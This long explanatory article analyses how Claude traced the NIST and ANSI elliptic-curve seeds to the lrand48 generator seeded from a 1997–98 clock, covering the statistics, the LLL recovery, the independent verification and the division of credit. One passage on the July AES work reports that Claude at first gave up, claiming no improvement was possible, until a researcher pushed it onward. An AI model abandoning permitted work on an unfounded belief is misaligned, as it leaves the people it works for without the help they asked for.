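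RANDU, an old generator, is a notorious example. Pavlic (2026) points out in *Pseudorandom Number Explorer*, an interactive teaching page, that RANDU's outputs appear independent until one looks at them in threes. RANDU multiplies its state by 65,539 and keeps the last 31 bits. As a result, every state is six times the previous one minus nine times the one before that, again keeping the last 31 bits. Anyone who sees three numbers in a row can test for this, whatever the starting state.

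Claude wrote a scanner, a program that tested whether pieces of each seed looked like consecutive outputs of a C-library generator.

### The zero bits

A 160-bit seed divides into five 32-bit words. Claude noticed that in some of the seeds, all five words started with a 0 bit.

The pattern is visible in the standard itself, because FIPS 186-2 prints each seed as five groups of eight hexadecimal digits, one group per word. Each digit stands for four bits, and the first of the four is 0 if the digit is between 0 and 7. The seed of the binary curve B-233 is

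74D59FF0 7F6B413D 0EA14B34 4B20A2DB 049B50C3

The five groups in B-233's seed begin with 7, 7, 0, 4 and 0, so each starts with a 0 bit. The same is true of B-283 (7, 7, 2, 2, 0), B-409 (4, 5, 7, 4, 4) and B-571 (2, 3, 4, 0, 7). The fifth binary curve, B-163, doesn't fit the pattern, since its groups begin with 8, 5, D, 7 and E. None of the prime curves fits it either. P-256's groups, for instance, begin with C, 8, 6, 1 and 8.

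A program that called lrand48 five times and stored each 31-bit result as a 32-bit word would produce exactly this.

Owen reports that Anthropic put the probability of the pattern arising by chance at 1 in 5,810. The following arithmetic reproduces that figure. If the bits of a seed are random, each word starts with a 0 half the time, and all five words do so with probability 1/32. FIPS 186-2 contains ten seeds, five for prime curves and five for binary curves. The chance that at least four of the ten have the pattern is

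Σ C(10, k) · (1/32)ᵏ · (31/32)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 4 to 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k seeds out of ten. Nearly all of the sum comes from the first term, the chance of exactly four, which is 1 in 6,041. The remaining terms bring the total to 1 in 5,810.

### How good a clue was it?

The chance of 1 in 5,810 applies only if somebody named the pattern before looking. People who search ten numbers for anything odd have many chances to find something. They might have been just as struck if every word had started with a 1, or ended with a 0, or if the oddity had appeared in 16-bit pieces. If a program tests 100 unrelated patterns, each as rare as this one, it has a 1.7 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance rises to 16 per cent with 1,000 patterns and about 50 per cent with 4,000, which a computer can test on ten short numbers almost instantly.

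Two things make the clue better than that. By Anthropic's account, the guess about C-library generators came before the pattern, and there are few such generators, so Claude had a specific reason to take missing top bits seriously. The four seeds also belong together. If luck had picked four of the ten seeds, all four would have come from the five binary curves only one time in 42. (That last calculation is itself an example of choosing a pattern after seeing the data, so it deserves only a little weight.)

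Even a real pattern would not have identified lrand48, because the C library's random function also returns 31 bits and would leave the same zeros. Distinguishing them requires checking whether the words follow lrand48's rule.

Recovering the generator's state is easy for the four binary seeds, because each word is missing only 17 of the state's 48 bits, and those bits can take just 131,072 values. B-233's first word is 1,960,157,168 in decimal. If the missing 17 bits are 39,203, the whole state is 256,921,720,363,299. One step of the generator turns this into a state whose top 31 bits are 2,137,735,485, or 7F6B413D in hexadecimal, which is the seed's second word. Three more steps give the other three words, 0EA14B34, 4B20A2DB and 049B50C3.

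If B-233's seed had been random apart from its zeros, the chance that any of the 131,072 possible endings would reproduce the last four words would have been about 1 in 10³². Claude could not realistically have tried enough patterns to find such a match by luck.

These four seeds had been in print since 2000, and the bounty hunters had them as extra targets. But nobody who accepted the passphrase account had a reason to look at the first bit of each word, because a seed made with SHA-1 could have that pattern only by chance.

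### The prime curves, one byte at a time

The prime curves' seeds were harder because the program that made them kept only one byte from each call. That byte contains just eight of the state's 48 bits, so about 1.1 trillion states are consistent with it.

But the 20 bytes are not independent. The first state determines all the later ones, so every further byte rules out most of the remaining possibilities. A miniature generator with three-digit states shows this. Let its rule be

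X → 37X + 11, keeping the last three digits

and let it output only the first of the three digits. Suppose the outputs are 4, 8 and 2. A hundred states begin with 4. Only 12 of them lead to a state that begins with 8, and of those 12 only one, 482, leads on to a state that begins with 2. (The sequence is 482, 845, 276.) The three visible digits are enough to fix all the hidden ones.

The state of lrand48 is 48 bits, or six bytes, so slightly more than six of a seed's 20 bytes should normally leave only one possible state.

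Claude used the LLL lattice-reduction algorithm, named after Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász, who published it in 1982. LLL is much faster than checking every possibility, as in the miniature example. Checking them all would still have been feasible, since a processor core that tests a billion states a second would get through 1.1 trillion in under 20 minutes.

A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the trees in an orchard, but it can have any number of dimensions. If several consecutive states of a linear congruential generator are treated as the coordinates of one point, the points for all possible starting states lie on a lattice, apart from a fixed shift caused by the added constant. This is because, without that shift, each coordinate is the remainder when a fixed multiple of the one before is divided by the modulus. When a generator reveals the leading digits of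 each state, an observer knows roughly where the point is and can recover the hidden digits by finding the lattice point closest to that position.

In two dimensions, anyone could find the nearest lattice point by eye. In many dimensions, the difficulty depends on the steps used to describe the lattice. The generator's multiplier gives a correct set of steps, but they are very long and point in nearly the same direction. Combining them to reach a given spot, and rounding to a whole number of each, can lead to a point far from the nearest one. The LLL algorithm finds short steps, nearly at right angles to one another, that describe the same lattice. With those, rounding usually gives the nearest point.

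LLL doesn't guarantee the shortest possible steps, and its results get worse as the number of dimensions grows. Several post-quantum signature schemes rely on lattice problems being hard in hundreds of dimensions. But this problem needs only a dozen or so, and at that size LLL runs in a fraction of a second and rarely fails.

The method was not new. In 1984, 13 years before the NSA ran its program, Alan Frieze, Ravi Kannan and Jeffrey Lagarias showed how to use lattice reduction against linear congruential generators that reveal only part of each state. Cryptographers also use the technique against badly implemented ECDSA. If a signer's secret number k always starts with several zero bits, lattice reduction can recover the private key from a modest number of signatures. An expert who had suspected a C-library generator would probably have thought of LLL early on, so the suspicion was rarer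 than the knowledge needed to test it.

Cook, by contrast, says in a footnote that the search took a lot of brute force, with some cleverness to come up with possibilities to check, and that even the cleverness was a kind of brute force at a higher level. That describes the scanner fairly well, since it tested one idea about the seeds after another, but not the recovery of the prime curves' states, where LLL replaces a search with a short calculation.

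Brute force would have worked there too. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Someone who knew the recipe could have started lrand48 from each second and generated 10,000 candidates. That would have taken about 13 trillion steps, or three and a half hours on one processor core at a billion steps a second. The graphics cards that Bernstein's team used in 2015 could have done it much faster. The bounty hunters had enough computing power for this search, but they were using it to guess sentences.

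### Running the generator backwards

LLL recovers a state from the middle of a run. The state that produced the first byte of P-256's seed, for example, came 36,821 steps after the program read the clock. Claude had to run the generator in reverse to get from there to the start.

Running a linear congruential generator backwards takes no more work than running it forwards. In the miniature generator, each step multiplies by 37 and adds 11. Subtracting 11, multiplying by 973 and keeping the last three digits undoes the step. This works because 37 × 973 is 36,001, which ends in 001, so multiplying by both numbers leaves the last three digits unchanged. For example, if the current state is 845, subtracting 11 gives 834, and 834 × 973 is 811,482, so the previous state was 482.

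Every odd number has an inverse when one keeps only the last 48 bits, meaning a number that multiplies with it to give 1. lrand48's multiplier is odd, and its inverse is 246,154,705,703,781. Each state therefore has exactly one possible earlier state, so one can trace the run back any number of steps. lrand48 lacks the irreversible step that designers of cryptographic generators usually include to protect earlier outputs if somebody learns the current state.

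The arithmetic can continue backward past the beginning of the run, with no sign of where to stop. However, srand48 always sets the lower 16 bits of the starting state to the constant 330E. Any state that ends in 330E is therefore a possible starting point, and its upper 32 bits are the starting value that would have produced it.

But 330E also turns up in the middle of long runs, because the lower 16 bits repeat every 65,536 steps. This doesn't matter for P-256, because its run reached the published seed in less than one cycle, so the first 330E on the way back is the real start. The run for P-224 was much longer. Valsorda's log lists its seed as candidate 7,026, so the start lies 140,501 steps before the state that produced the seed's first byte. On the way back from that state, 330E appears after 9,429 steps and again after 74,965, but neither is the real start.

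One way to recognise the false starting points is to count the bytes the program generated before the seed. The program used 20 bytes per candidate, so this count must be a multiple of 20. For P-224, the three possible starting points imply 9,428, 74,964 and 140,500 earlier bytes, and only 140,500 is a multiple of 20.

The other test is the date. The upper 32 bits of a state, read as a Unix timestamp, can represent any second from 1970 to 2106, so a random value has about a 1 in 68 chance of falling in 1997 or 1998. For P-224, the state 140,501 steps back gives 3 April 1998.

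One date in the right period would be weak evidence, but there are more. Owen reports that all ten prime-curve seeds Claude examined, the five from NIST and five from the examples in ANSI X9.62, led back to times between May 1997 and April 1998. Some of the ten share a run, and Valsorda's log shows six separate starting values. If those six had been random numbers, the chance that all of them would land in 1997 or 1998 is roughly 1 in 100 billion. (The four binary seeds lead back to February 1984 unless one doubles the starting value.)

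The dates are strong evidence because Claude did not need to assume when the seeds were generated to recover the states. A search through every second of 1997 and 1998 could only have returned dates from those two years. The LLL calculation used only the published bytes and the generator's constants, so it could have produced a date in 1973 or 2090.

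## How was the reconstruction checked?

Checking Claude's answer requires none of the reasoning used to find it, and no lattices or elliptic curves. For P-256, a person calls srand48 with 871696354, discards the first 36,820 bytes, and compares the next 20 with the seed NIST printed in 2000. Checking all five NIST prime curves this way takes 256,620 calls to the generator, which a laptop completes in a fraction of a second.

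Starting the generator one second late produces 20 completely different bytes. The comparison therefore either succeeds on all 160 bits or fails obviously, and nobody has to judge whether a near match is good enough.

### Two programs

Anthropic published short Python code that, according to Owen, regenerates the curve seeds and the base points of six curves. Owen writes that the company's report lists the timestamps and iteration counts needed to run it. Python's standard library has no lrand48, but a programmer can write the generator's rule in a line or two.

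The code is short enough for a reader to check that it doesn't just store the five seeds and print them, which would be easy to hide in a long program. It takes five starting values and five candidate numbers, 64 decimal digits in total, and produces 200 hexadecimal digits that match the federal standard.

Owen tells readers that running the code "should print the exact published seeds", which suggests that he had not run it himself. To verify the claim, Valsorda wrote his own version in a different language, Go, and published the program and its log.

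Regenerating a seed from a known candidate number shows that the bytes came from the generator, but not that the earlier candidates failed the ANSI X9.62 tests. Valsorda's program therefore ran every candidate through those tests, which meant testing about 11,000 curves for prime order.

The program accepted 21 candidates. Ten are published seeds, five from the NIST prime curves and five from the ANSI examples. The other 11, the skipped candidates, passed every test Valsorda could identify but never appeared in a standard.

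The generator part of the recipe reproduces every bit of every seed, but the selection part is only approximately right. Running the generator from each of the five starting values and stopping at the first candidate that Valsorda's program accepts gives the published seeds of P-192, P-384 and P-521. For the other two curves, this method stops too early, at candidate 876 for P-256 and candidate 777 for P-224.

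Even the three successes depend partly on hindsight, because Valsorda inferred the rule against orders with more bits than the prime p from the seeds themselves. He ruled out a stricter version, that the order must be smaller than p, because one of the published 239-bit ANSI curves breaks it. The original program either applied some further condition or had a bug, and Valsorda says he found no explanation that fits.

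Anthropic's figures agree with Valsorda's. Owen reports that the P-256 run skipped one usable candidate, the P-224 run three and the ANSI runs seven, which again makes 11. The two counts may not be fully independent. Valsorda writes that "we explored a number of explanations" for the gaps, so he and the Anthropic team had probably shared their findings.

### Could the match be a coincidence?

Antipov says that the regenerated bits practically exclude coincidence. Counting the possible outputs shows how thoroughly they do.

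Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶, and each second is a possible starting value. The longest run reached its published NIST seed at candidate 7,026, so 2¹³ (8,192) candidates per run are enough to cover all five. Multiplying the two gives 2³⁹ possible outputs, about 550 billion.

There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible curve seeds. If P-256's seed had nothing to do with lrand48, the chance of finding it anywhere among those outputs would be

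2³⁹ / 2¹⁶⁰ = 1 / 2¹²¹

or about 1 in 2.7 × 10³⁶. For all five seeds to turn up by luck, the chance is that number multiplied by itself five times, about 1 in 10¹⁸².

Claude might have tried many generators, many ways of cutting their output into bytes and many ways of reading a clock before one combination worked. Testing more combinations raises the chance of a false match, which was also the objection to the zero bits. But even if Claude had tried a billion combinations, each with all 2³⁹ outputs, the chance of a false match on a single seed would be only about 1 in 10²⁷.

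Another argument does not depend on the dates. Because lrand48 has 2⁴⁸ internal states, this recipe can produce at most 2⁴⁸ different 20-byte strings, whatever the starting value and however long the generator runs. That is at most one in 2¹¹² of all possible seeds. If P-256's seed had been made in some other way, a search for a starting value that yields it would almost certainly have found none.

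A sentence that hashed to one of the seeds would have been just as convincing, but no one found one. Checking a passphrase takes one hash, and a false match was never a realistic danger. The graphics cards in the Bernstein team's experiment made seven billion guesses a second. At that speed, three years would allow about 2⁵⁹ guesses, and the chance that any of them would match one of five unrelated seeds is less than 1 in 10²⁹.

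### The claim and the prize

The Anthropic team claimed the full bounty on 15 October 2026 at 01:07:51 UTC. Valsorda can give the time to the second presumably because, under the rules in his 2023 announcement, his mail server's timestamp decided who was first. Under the same rules, the offer would expire if the answer became public, so the team had to submit its claim before Anthropic published anything.

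Anthropic posted its report about 40 hours later, on the afternoon of 16 October, and Valsorda posted the log within two hours of that. He therefore had less than two days to write and run his program, which is enough for such a small job. According to Cook, the verification came before the award.

The ten people Valsorda names as the solvers chose to donate the prize, which tripled it to $36,864 under his terms. It went to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, a service that issues free certificates to websites. Robinson confirmed the gift for ISRG on 29 October. Valsorda also promised T-shirts to the team and the bounty's contributors, and stickers printed with the starting values.

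### How independent was the check?

Valsorda does not work for Anthropic and wrote his program himself. He also had a financial reason to be careful, because he had personally guaranteed the bounty and a charitable donation tripled the cost.

He was not neutral, however, because he had hoped the seeds would turn out to have an ordinary origin. He thought the NIST curves were sound before the discovery, and he says he offered the bounty partly because speculation had harmed confidence in them.

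Two of the ten solvers were already connected to the bounty. Amir Omidi was one of the eleven people whom Valsorda thanked for contributing to it, and Steve Weis's research had inspired it. The team did not keep the money, so Omidi did not profit from a prize he had helped to fund.

These connections could not have affected the result. NIST printed the seeds in 2000, the manuals for Unix-like systems give the generator's constants, and neither Anthropic nor Valsorda could have altered the seeds or the constants. Someone who distrusts them both can write a third program in an afternoon. The connections would matter much more if the check had required judgment, such as assessing a witness's memory.

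No third reproduction appears to have been published. Cook and Robinson report the result without saying that they repeated the calculation. Other people have probably run the code, since it takes little effort, but anyone who gets the expected 200 digits has little reason to publish that.

Neither NIST nor the NSA appears to have commented on the finding. Their silence doesn't weaken the match, but the NSA might be able to provide information that can't be calculated, such as the original program or the name of the person who ran it. NIST probably has less to offer. It told Weis in 2019 that it had no documents on the seeds.

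### What a match leaves to inference

The reproduction proves that specific outputs of one generator equal the published seeds. Somebody almost certainly made the seeds with that generator, since the only alternative is a coincidence with the probability just calculated.

The starting states point to the C library's lrand48 rather than Java's built-in random number generator. Both use the same multiplier and added constant, so the seeds' bytes alone don't show which was used. But all the prime-curve runs go back to states that end in 330E, the constant that srand48 puts there, while Java sets its first state by a different rule. A programmer could have copied the whole scheme into their own program, but would have had little reason to when the library already provided it.

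The bytes don't show who ran the program, so the link to the NSA depends on what Menezes and Solinas said. This is good evidence about where the seeds came from, and nobody disputes it. But Solinas was wrong about how the program worked, which is a reason for some caution about his claim that Reiter wrote it.

It is also an inference, though a strong one, that the starting values were clock readings, since they all fall in the right period. It is harder to tell whether the clock was right, because no log or dated file has turned up to compare it with. The latest of the five readings is from 3 April 1998, and NIST published all the seeds in July 1999, so the clock can't have been more than about 15 months slow. The only evidence limiting how fast it could have been is that Solinas and others also placed the work around 1997. An error of a few hours is plausible for a computer of that period.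 It would barely change the dates, but it would remove most of the support for the idea that the NSA ran the program in the evenings and at weekends.

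## Which other published numbers does the recipe explain?

Claude accounted for fourteen of the fifteen curve seeds that Valsorda had listed for the bounty. It also traced the base points of six curves, which the bounty did not cover. But the recipe for P-256 explains only the ten prime-curve seeds. The other four, for binary curves, came from the same generator used in a different way, and the six base points came from a different generator.

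### The ANSI examples

ANSI X9.62 printed seven of these prime curves as examples. NIST adopted two, which ANSI called prime192v1 and prime256v1, as P-192 and P-256. It never recommended the other five, although some cryptographic libraries still list them. According to the log that Valsorda published, those five follow the recipe to the last bit. They came from two runs in May 1997, one of which also produced P-192:

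| Curve | Starting value | Candidate number | Seed begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| prime239v1 | 863711343 | 2,185 | E43B |
| prime239v2 | 863711343 | 2,320 | E8B4 |
| prime239v3 | 863711343 | 3,048 | 7D73 |
| P-192 (prime192v1) | 863966734 | 139 | 3045 |
| prime192v3 | 863966734 | 5,228 | C469 |
| prime192v2 | 863966734 | 6,013 | 31A9 |

The run for the 239-bit curves started at 15:49:03 UTC on 15 May 1997, nearly three days before the run for P-192. It is the earliest known use of the program. It was shortly before noon on a Thursday in Maryland, so not all the runs took place in the evening or at a weekend.

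The shared runs link the published seeds to one another without reference to a clock. From the state that produced the first byte of P-192's seed, 101,780 more steps lead to the first byte of prime192v3's, and another 15,700 lead to prime192v2's. Someone who had recovered P-192's state could have found the other two seeds by continuing to run the generator. If the seeds were unrelated, the chance of a particular one appearing within the next 10,000 candidates would be about 1 in 10⁴⁴.

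The log also shows that the program found prime192v3 before prime192v2. Whoever numbered the curves did not follow that order, perhaps because somebody copied them into the draft standard by hand.

One program made all ten seeds, so the five extra examples almost certainly came from the NSA too. The recipe does not explain every seed in the ANSI document. For example, the seeds that spell out Minghua Qu's name clearly had a different origin.

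### The binary curves and the halved clock

The missing top bits in the seeds of B-233, B-283, B-409 and B-571 revealed the use of lrand48. The program that generated these seeds needed only five calls per seed, while the prime-curve program needed 20.

Running the generator backwards from these four seeds gives starting values that, read as Unix timestamps, fall in February 1984. The seeds can't have been made then, because Victor Miller and Neal Koblitz first proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985, and SHA-1, which turns the seeds into curves, dates from 1995. Owen reports that doubling the timestamps gives 17 April 1998, and that Anthropic therefore suggests the program may have halved the clock reading before using it.

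In UTC, 17 April 1998 began 892,771,200 seconds after the start of 1970 and lasted 86,400 seconds. Halving every timestamp from that day gives numbers from 446,385,600 to 446,428,799. Read as timestamps, the first is 5,166.5 days after the start of 1970, which is noon on 23 February 1984, and the last is one second before midnight that night. Timestamps from the whole of 17 April 1998 fall within twelve hours in 1984 when halved, because a halved timestamp represents the moment midway between the start of 1970 and the real time.

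If the program kept only whole numbers when it halved the clock reading, the seeds can't show which of two neighbouring seconds the clock had reached. For example, 892,814,400 and 892,814,401 both become 446,407,200.

The evidence for lrand48 in these four seeds is much stronger than the evidence for the halving. A single generator state reproduces all five words of B-233's seed, whatever the date means. Anthropic proposed the halving after the first reading gave an impossible date, and other explanations are possible. The computer's clock might have been wrong by 14 years, although a clock that loses its setting usually resets to a round date such as 1 January 1980. Or the clock might have counted from the beginning of 1984, in which case the same numbers would mean 22 February 1998, which also falls between the other runs. However, Unix-like systems count from 1970, and the prime-curve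 program evidently did too.

The corrected date supports the halving explanation because it falls exactly two weeks after the run for P-224 and more than a year before NIST published the binary curves. A random 32-bit number, when doubled, has only about a 1 in 270 chance of giving a date between May 1997 and April 1998. That would be fairly good evidence if doubling were the only repair available, but with ten equally simple repairs to try, the chance that at least one would give a date in that period is about 1 in 27. The halving explanation is probably right, but it is far less certain than the dates for the prime curves, which needed no correction.

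It is also unclear why anyone would halve a clock reading. Programmers sometimes drop a binary digit so that a computer does not treat a large number as negative, and dropping the last digit halves the number. Timestamps in 1998 were too small to need this, but a cautious programmer might have done it anyway.

Valsorda's log covers only the prime curves, and nobody else appears to have published an independent check of the binary dates.

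### B-163

In a postscript, Valsorda credits the Anthropic team with working out the binary seeds as well, and adds "but no one uses those, so who cares". That slightly overstates the result, because Antipov and Owen both report that one binary seed remains unexplained. Antipov identifies it as B-163's, which is

85E25BFE 5C86226C DB12016F 7553F9D0 E693A268

Three of this seed's words start with a 1 bit, so they can't be whole outputs of lrand48, which always start with a 0 bit. If the program had instead kept one byte per call, as it did for the prime curves, those 0 bits would not appear in the seed. But then the LLL calculation that worked on ten other seeds should have worked on this one, and Anthropic presumably tried it.

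This seed may have come from another generator, or from different bits of lrand48's output. It could also have come from a passphrase, if Solinas hashed a joke for this one curve and later remembered doing it for all of them. That would reconcile his story with the other nine seeds in the federal standard. His recollection is the only evidence for this, and searching for the sentence would run into the same difficulties as before.

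B-163 would be a poor choice today even with a fully documented seed. The best general attack on it takes about 2⁸¹ steps, and the minimum in current US government guidance is 2¹¹².

### Base points

A standard curve has a base point as well as a seed, and the NSA had not explained how it chose the base points either. Owen reports that the base points of six curves from May 1997, including P-192, came from the random number generator in FreeLIP, a library by Arjen Lenstra. These must be the six curves in the table, since no other published prime curves date from that month. According to Anthropic, nobody had explained any NIST base point before. Antipov reports that Claude explained the base points of P-192 and several ANSI curves, but not those of P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521.

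FreeLIP was a free collection of C functions for arithmetic on very large whole numbers. C's built-in number types then held 32 or 64 bits, so a program working with 192-bit coordinates needed a library like this or its own equivalent. Lenstra, one of the inventors of LLL, specialized in factoring large numbers.

To pick a base point on one of these curves, a program can choose a random x smaller than p and calculate x³ − 3x + b. About half the time the result has a square root mod p, which serves as y. Otherwise the program tries another x. This method needs random numbers as long as p, and a large-number library with its own generator is a convenient source. Assembling them from pieces of lrand48's output would have taken extra code.

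### Does the choice of base point matter?

The choice of point makes essentially no difference to how hard it is to recover a private key. On the NIST prime curves, the multiples of any point except zero include all the other points. *Elliptic Curve Cryptography in Practice*, by Bos, Halderman and colleagues, calls such a point a generator of the group of points.

If somebody had chosen a special base point G for which they could solve the discrete logarithm problem, they could also solve it for any other base point H on the same curve. Given a public key Q that is a multiple of H, they would find h and q such that H = hG and Q = qG. The private key is then q/h mod n.

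For example, in a group with 23 elements, if H = 5G and Q = 17G, the private key is the number that gives 17 when multiplied by 5, mod 23. That number is 8, because 5 × 8 = 40, which leaves 17 after division by 23. The special base point was therefore no weaker than H, and anyone who could solve the problem for G would have broken the entire curve.

A base point can be dangerous when an attacker chooses it after seeing a public key. In January 2020 Microsoft patched a flaw of this kind in Windows, which the NSA had reported. Windows compared the public key in a certificate with one it trusted, but did not properly check that the certificate used the standard base point. An attacker could use the trusted public key, Q, as the base point. Since Q is 1 times Q, the matching private key was 1, and the attacker could sign forged certificates with it. This attack fails against software that accepts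 only NIST's base points, because NIST fixed them before users generated their keys.

The relation between two points can also matter, as it did in Dual_EC_DRBG. The P-256 version used the curve's standard base point as P, but whoever chose the second point could have arranged the backdoor no matter how P was chosen.

The lack of an explanation for the other four base points therefore matters more to the history of the curves than to their security.

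### Traces of the software

The results look like the output of several small programs, or of one program that somebody kept changing. The code for the prime-curve seeds used the same generator and took one byte per call in all six known runs, from May 1997 to April 1998. If the halving is right, the binary-curve code, run two weeks after the last of these, treated the clock and the generator's output differently. B-163's seed suggests another method, or an earlier version of this one.

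Claude explained the base points of all six May curves but none of those from August 1997 or April 1998, even though the method for generating seeds had not changed. Somebody may have replaced FreeLIP over the summer, or rewritten only the part of the program that chose base points.

Alternatively, the later programs may still have used FreeLIP's generator but started it differently, or drawn other numbers from it first. Fast methods of counting the points on a curve use random numbers in some steps. If the counting code shared a generator with the code that picked the base point, the base point would depend on how many numbers the counting had already used. Reproducing it could then require details of the NSA's program that its published output does not reveal.

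## How much of the work did Claude do, and how much did people do?

According to Anthropic, people chose the question, wrote the prompt and checked the answer, and Claude did everything in between. Nearly all the evidence for this division of work comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude. Valsorda's log proves that the recipe is right, but it doesn't show whether Claude or a person first thought of lrand48, because the seeds would match either way.

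| Step | Who did it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | Anthropic says it wanted to settle concerns about ECDSA |
| Looking for a passphrase | People, without success | Owen reports attempts by Anthropic employees, among others |
| Writing the prompt | An Anthropic employee | Faridi |
| Guessing a C-library generator | Claude | Owen |
| Writing the scanner | Claude | Owen |
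| Recovering the generator's states and the dates | Claude | Owen and Antipov |
| Explaining the binary seeds and the base points | Claude, perhaps with help | Antipov credits Claude with the base points; Valsorda credits the team with the binary seeds |
| Checking the answer | Valsorda, and presumably the team | Valsorda's program and log |
| Writing the report | Presumably people | Anthropic uses "we" for the team |

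Earlier work by people also helped. Weis had been asking about the seeds since 2019, and Valsorda's bounty announcement listed fifteen of them on one page. The problem also suited a machine, because a proposed recipe either reproduces all 160 bits of a seed or fails, so Claude could tell that it was right without asking anyone.

### The account the employee left out

In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude and, Faridi reports, did not mention the passphrase account. That may have helped a good deal. The searchers who started from Solinas's recollection, some of them at Anthropic, had spent their effort guessing sentences. A language model's answer depends heavily on the background in its prompt, and describing the humorous message would have steered Claude toward writing a better password cracker.

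But the story was very likely in Claude's training data anyway, because Weis and Valsorda had both published it in 2023, three years before the model was built. So the omission removed a push towards the wrong answer, though Claude could probably still have come up with that answer. The omission also gave no hint of the right answer, since somebody who had never heard of the joke would still have to think of the C library.

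Running the same prompt many times, with and without a sentence about Solinas's message, would measure the effect. If each run takes half an hour, the experiment is easy to run. Anthropic does not appear to have reported one, so any estimate of the effect is a guess.

How much credit the employee deserves also depends on why they left the account out of the prompt. If they had come to doubt it, they had already taken the first half of the decisive step, but if they only wanted to keep the prompt short, they were lucky. Nothing published seems to establish the reason.

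### What took under half an hour

Antipov applies the time figure to one result, the origin of the seeds for the five NIST prime curves. In that time, Claude started from the question and traced the seeds to a pseudorandom number generator initialized from the clock.

It is less clear whether the half-hour includes the other results. The five ANSI examples would have added little time, since the same calculation works on them. Claude must have looked at the binary seeds early, because the clue came from their zero bits, but the idea that the program halved the clock reading could have come later. The base points needed a different generator from a different library, so tracing them was in effect a second investigation. No account gives the time it took.

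The figure does not cover the employees' earlier attempts, the checking, the search for a rule that would explain the skipped candidates, or the writing. The employee posed the problem in October and the team claimed the bounty early on 15 October, so most of that work took at most two weeks. Anthropic's report followed a day later.

The half-hour figure is also elapsed time, which is a poor measure of effort if many copies of a model work at once. LLL is so fast that very little of that time can have gone into arithmetic. Most of it presumably went into forming ideas, writing code and discarding what didn't work.

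### The ten people

Valsorda names ten people at Anthropic as the solvers: Nicholas Carlini, Paul Crowley, Henry de Valence, Ava Howell, Iain McGinniss, Amir Omidi, Lucy Sweet, Zack Voase, Steve Weis and John Wood. He doesn't say what each of them did. Weis's earlier inquiry and Omidi's contribution to the bounty fund are public, but neither shows what the two men did in October. The employee who wrote the prompt may or may not be one of the ten.

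Valsorda doesn't mention Claude in his post. He writes that the ten "solved the riddle", so someone who read only his post would assume that people had found the answer by themselves, though he links to Anthropic's report for the details. Robinson, writing for the charity that received the prize, also calls the solvers "a team of researchers at Anthropic". The title of Anthropic's report credits Claude. These descriptions need not conflict, since a bounty has to go to somebody who can claim it.

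Ten names is a long list for a job that took a model half an hour. Perhaps it includes employees who had searched for the passphrase in earlier years, or people who later worked on the base points and the skipped candidates. It may also include people who contributed only a little.

### What Anthropic has not disclosed

Anthropic released enough for anyone to check the answer, but it does not appear to have published what a reader would need to judge how well Claude performed.

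How much of the work was Claude's depends first on how the employee worded the prompt, and all we know about the wording is one thing it left out. If the employee wrote "find out where these numbers came from", Claude came up with the idea of a C-library generator. If the employee added that a programmer in 1997 might have taken a shortcut, the employee supplied much of that idea.

How much Claude did depends as much on the data in the prompt as on its wording. The zero bits appear only in the seeds for the binary curves, which get little attention. If an employee pasted in all ten seeds from the federal standard, the prompt already contained the clue, but if it had only the five prime-curve seeds, Claude had to think of looking at the others. Anthropic's figure of 1 in 5,810 for the zero bits is consistent with counting ten seeds, so Claude had all ten by the time somebody calculated it,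 but this doesn't show how Claude got them.

A transcript would answer that. It would also show whether anyone stepped in and whether Claude considered the passphrase account before turning to generators. Without one, Anthropic's summary is the only source for the order of events.

The number of attempts is also unknown. A model that finds the answer in one run out of 20 on average will find it at least once in 50 runs about 92 per cent of the time. Anthropic could then truthfully report that Claude had solved the problem in under half an hour, even though any single run would probably have failed. The number of attempts matters a lot for predicting how the same model will do on the next problem, though it doesn't affect whether this answer is correct.

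It is also unclear which tools Claude could use. It wrote a scanner, so it could presumably run code. With internet access, it could have looked up the federal standard, the manual pages for lrand48 and the source code of FreeLIP, the library used for six of the base points. Without access, it would have had to reproduce that obscure library's generator from memory, or someone would have had to supply it.

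The cost and the exact model are unknown. TWiT's *ECDSA's Curves Origins* (2026), the web page for a podcast episode about the discovery, calls the model "an unreleased AI", which fits Anthropic's phrase "internal research version". Nobody outside Anthropic can therefore say how far ahead it was of the models customers could use that month.

### The July results

Anthropic had disclosed far more about its previous cryptographic results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which it published on 28 July 2026, describes two attacks that a model called Claude Mythos Preview developed. The first halves the effective key length of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The second targets a weakened form of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, that uses seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. This attack is 200 to 800 times faster than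 the best earlier one of its kind, but still far too slow to use.

Each result cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's prices. The HAWK attack took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify. Several copies of the model worked on it together, exchanging messages. A researcher who knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography supervised them, mostly giving advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. At the HAWK attack's hourly rate, half an hour would cost roughly $800. That figure indicates only the likely scale, because the October model may have had a different price and a different number of copies running.

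For AES, Anthropic published the researcher's messages, typing errors included, and Claude's written reasoning from the session that produced the main idea. The software developer Willison (2026) called the prompts the best part of the report, and they are certainly the most useful part for dividing the credit. Claude at first gave up on AES, saying that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. The researcher replied that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve" and needed a good amount of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own setup to look for new ideas. Later the researcher moved it on to the seven-round version, told it to stop looking for simple attacks, and refused to let it switch to another cipher.

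None of those messages contains any cryptography. A person chose the target and kept Claude on it, and Claude had the mathematical idea. Anyone can confirm this division of work by reading the messages, which isn't possible for the October result. The AES episode also makes the omitted passphrase account look more important. Claude started with a discouraging belief about AES, and a person had to talk Claude out of acting on it. A misleading belief about the seeds might have held Claude back in the same way.

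The two projects differ most in how hard the results were to check. Claude found the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. Anthropic puts the human effort at several hundred hours, including learning the necessary cryptography and preparing the paper. For the curve seeds, a laptop can check the answer in a fraction of a second. That may be why Anthropic released less this time, though it leaves less evidence for people who want to know what Claude can do.

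### Was it brute force?

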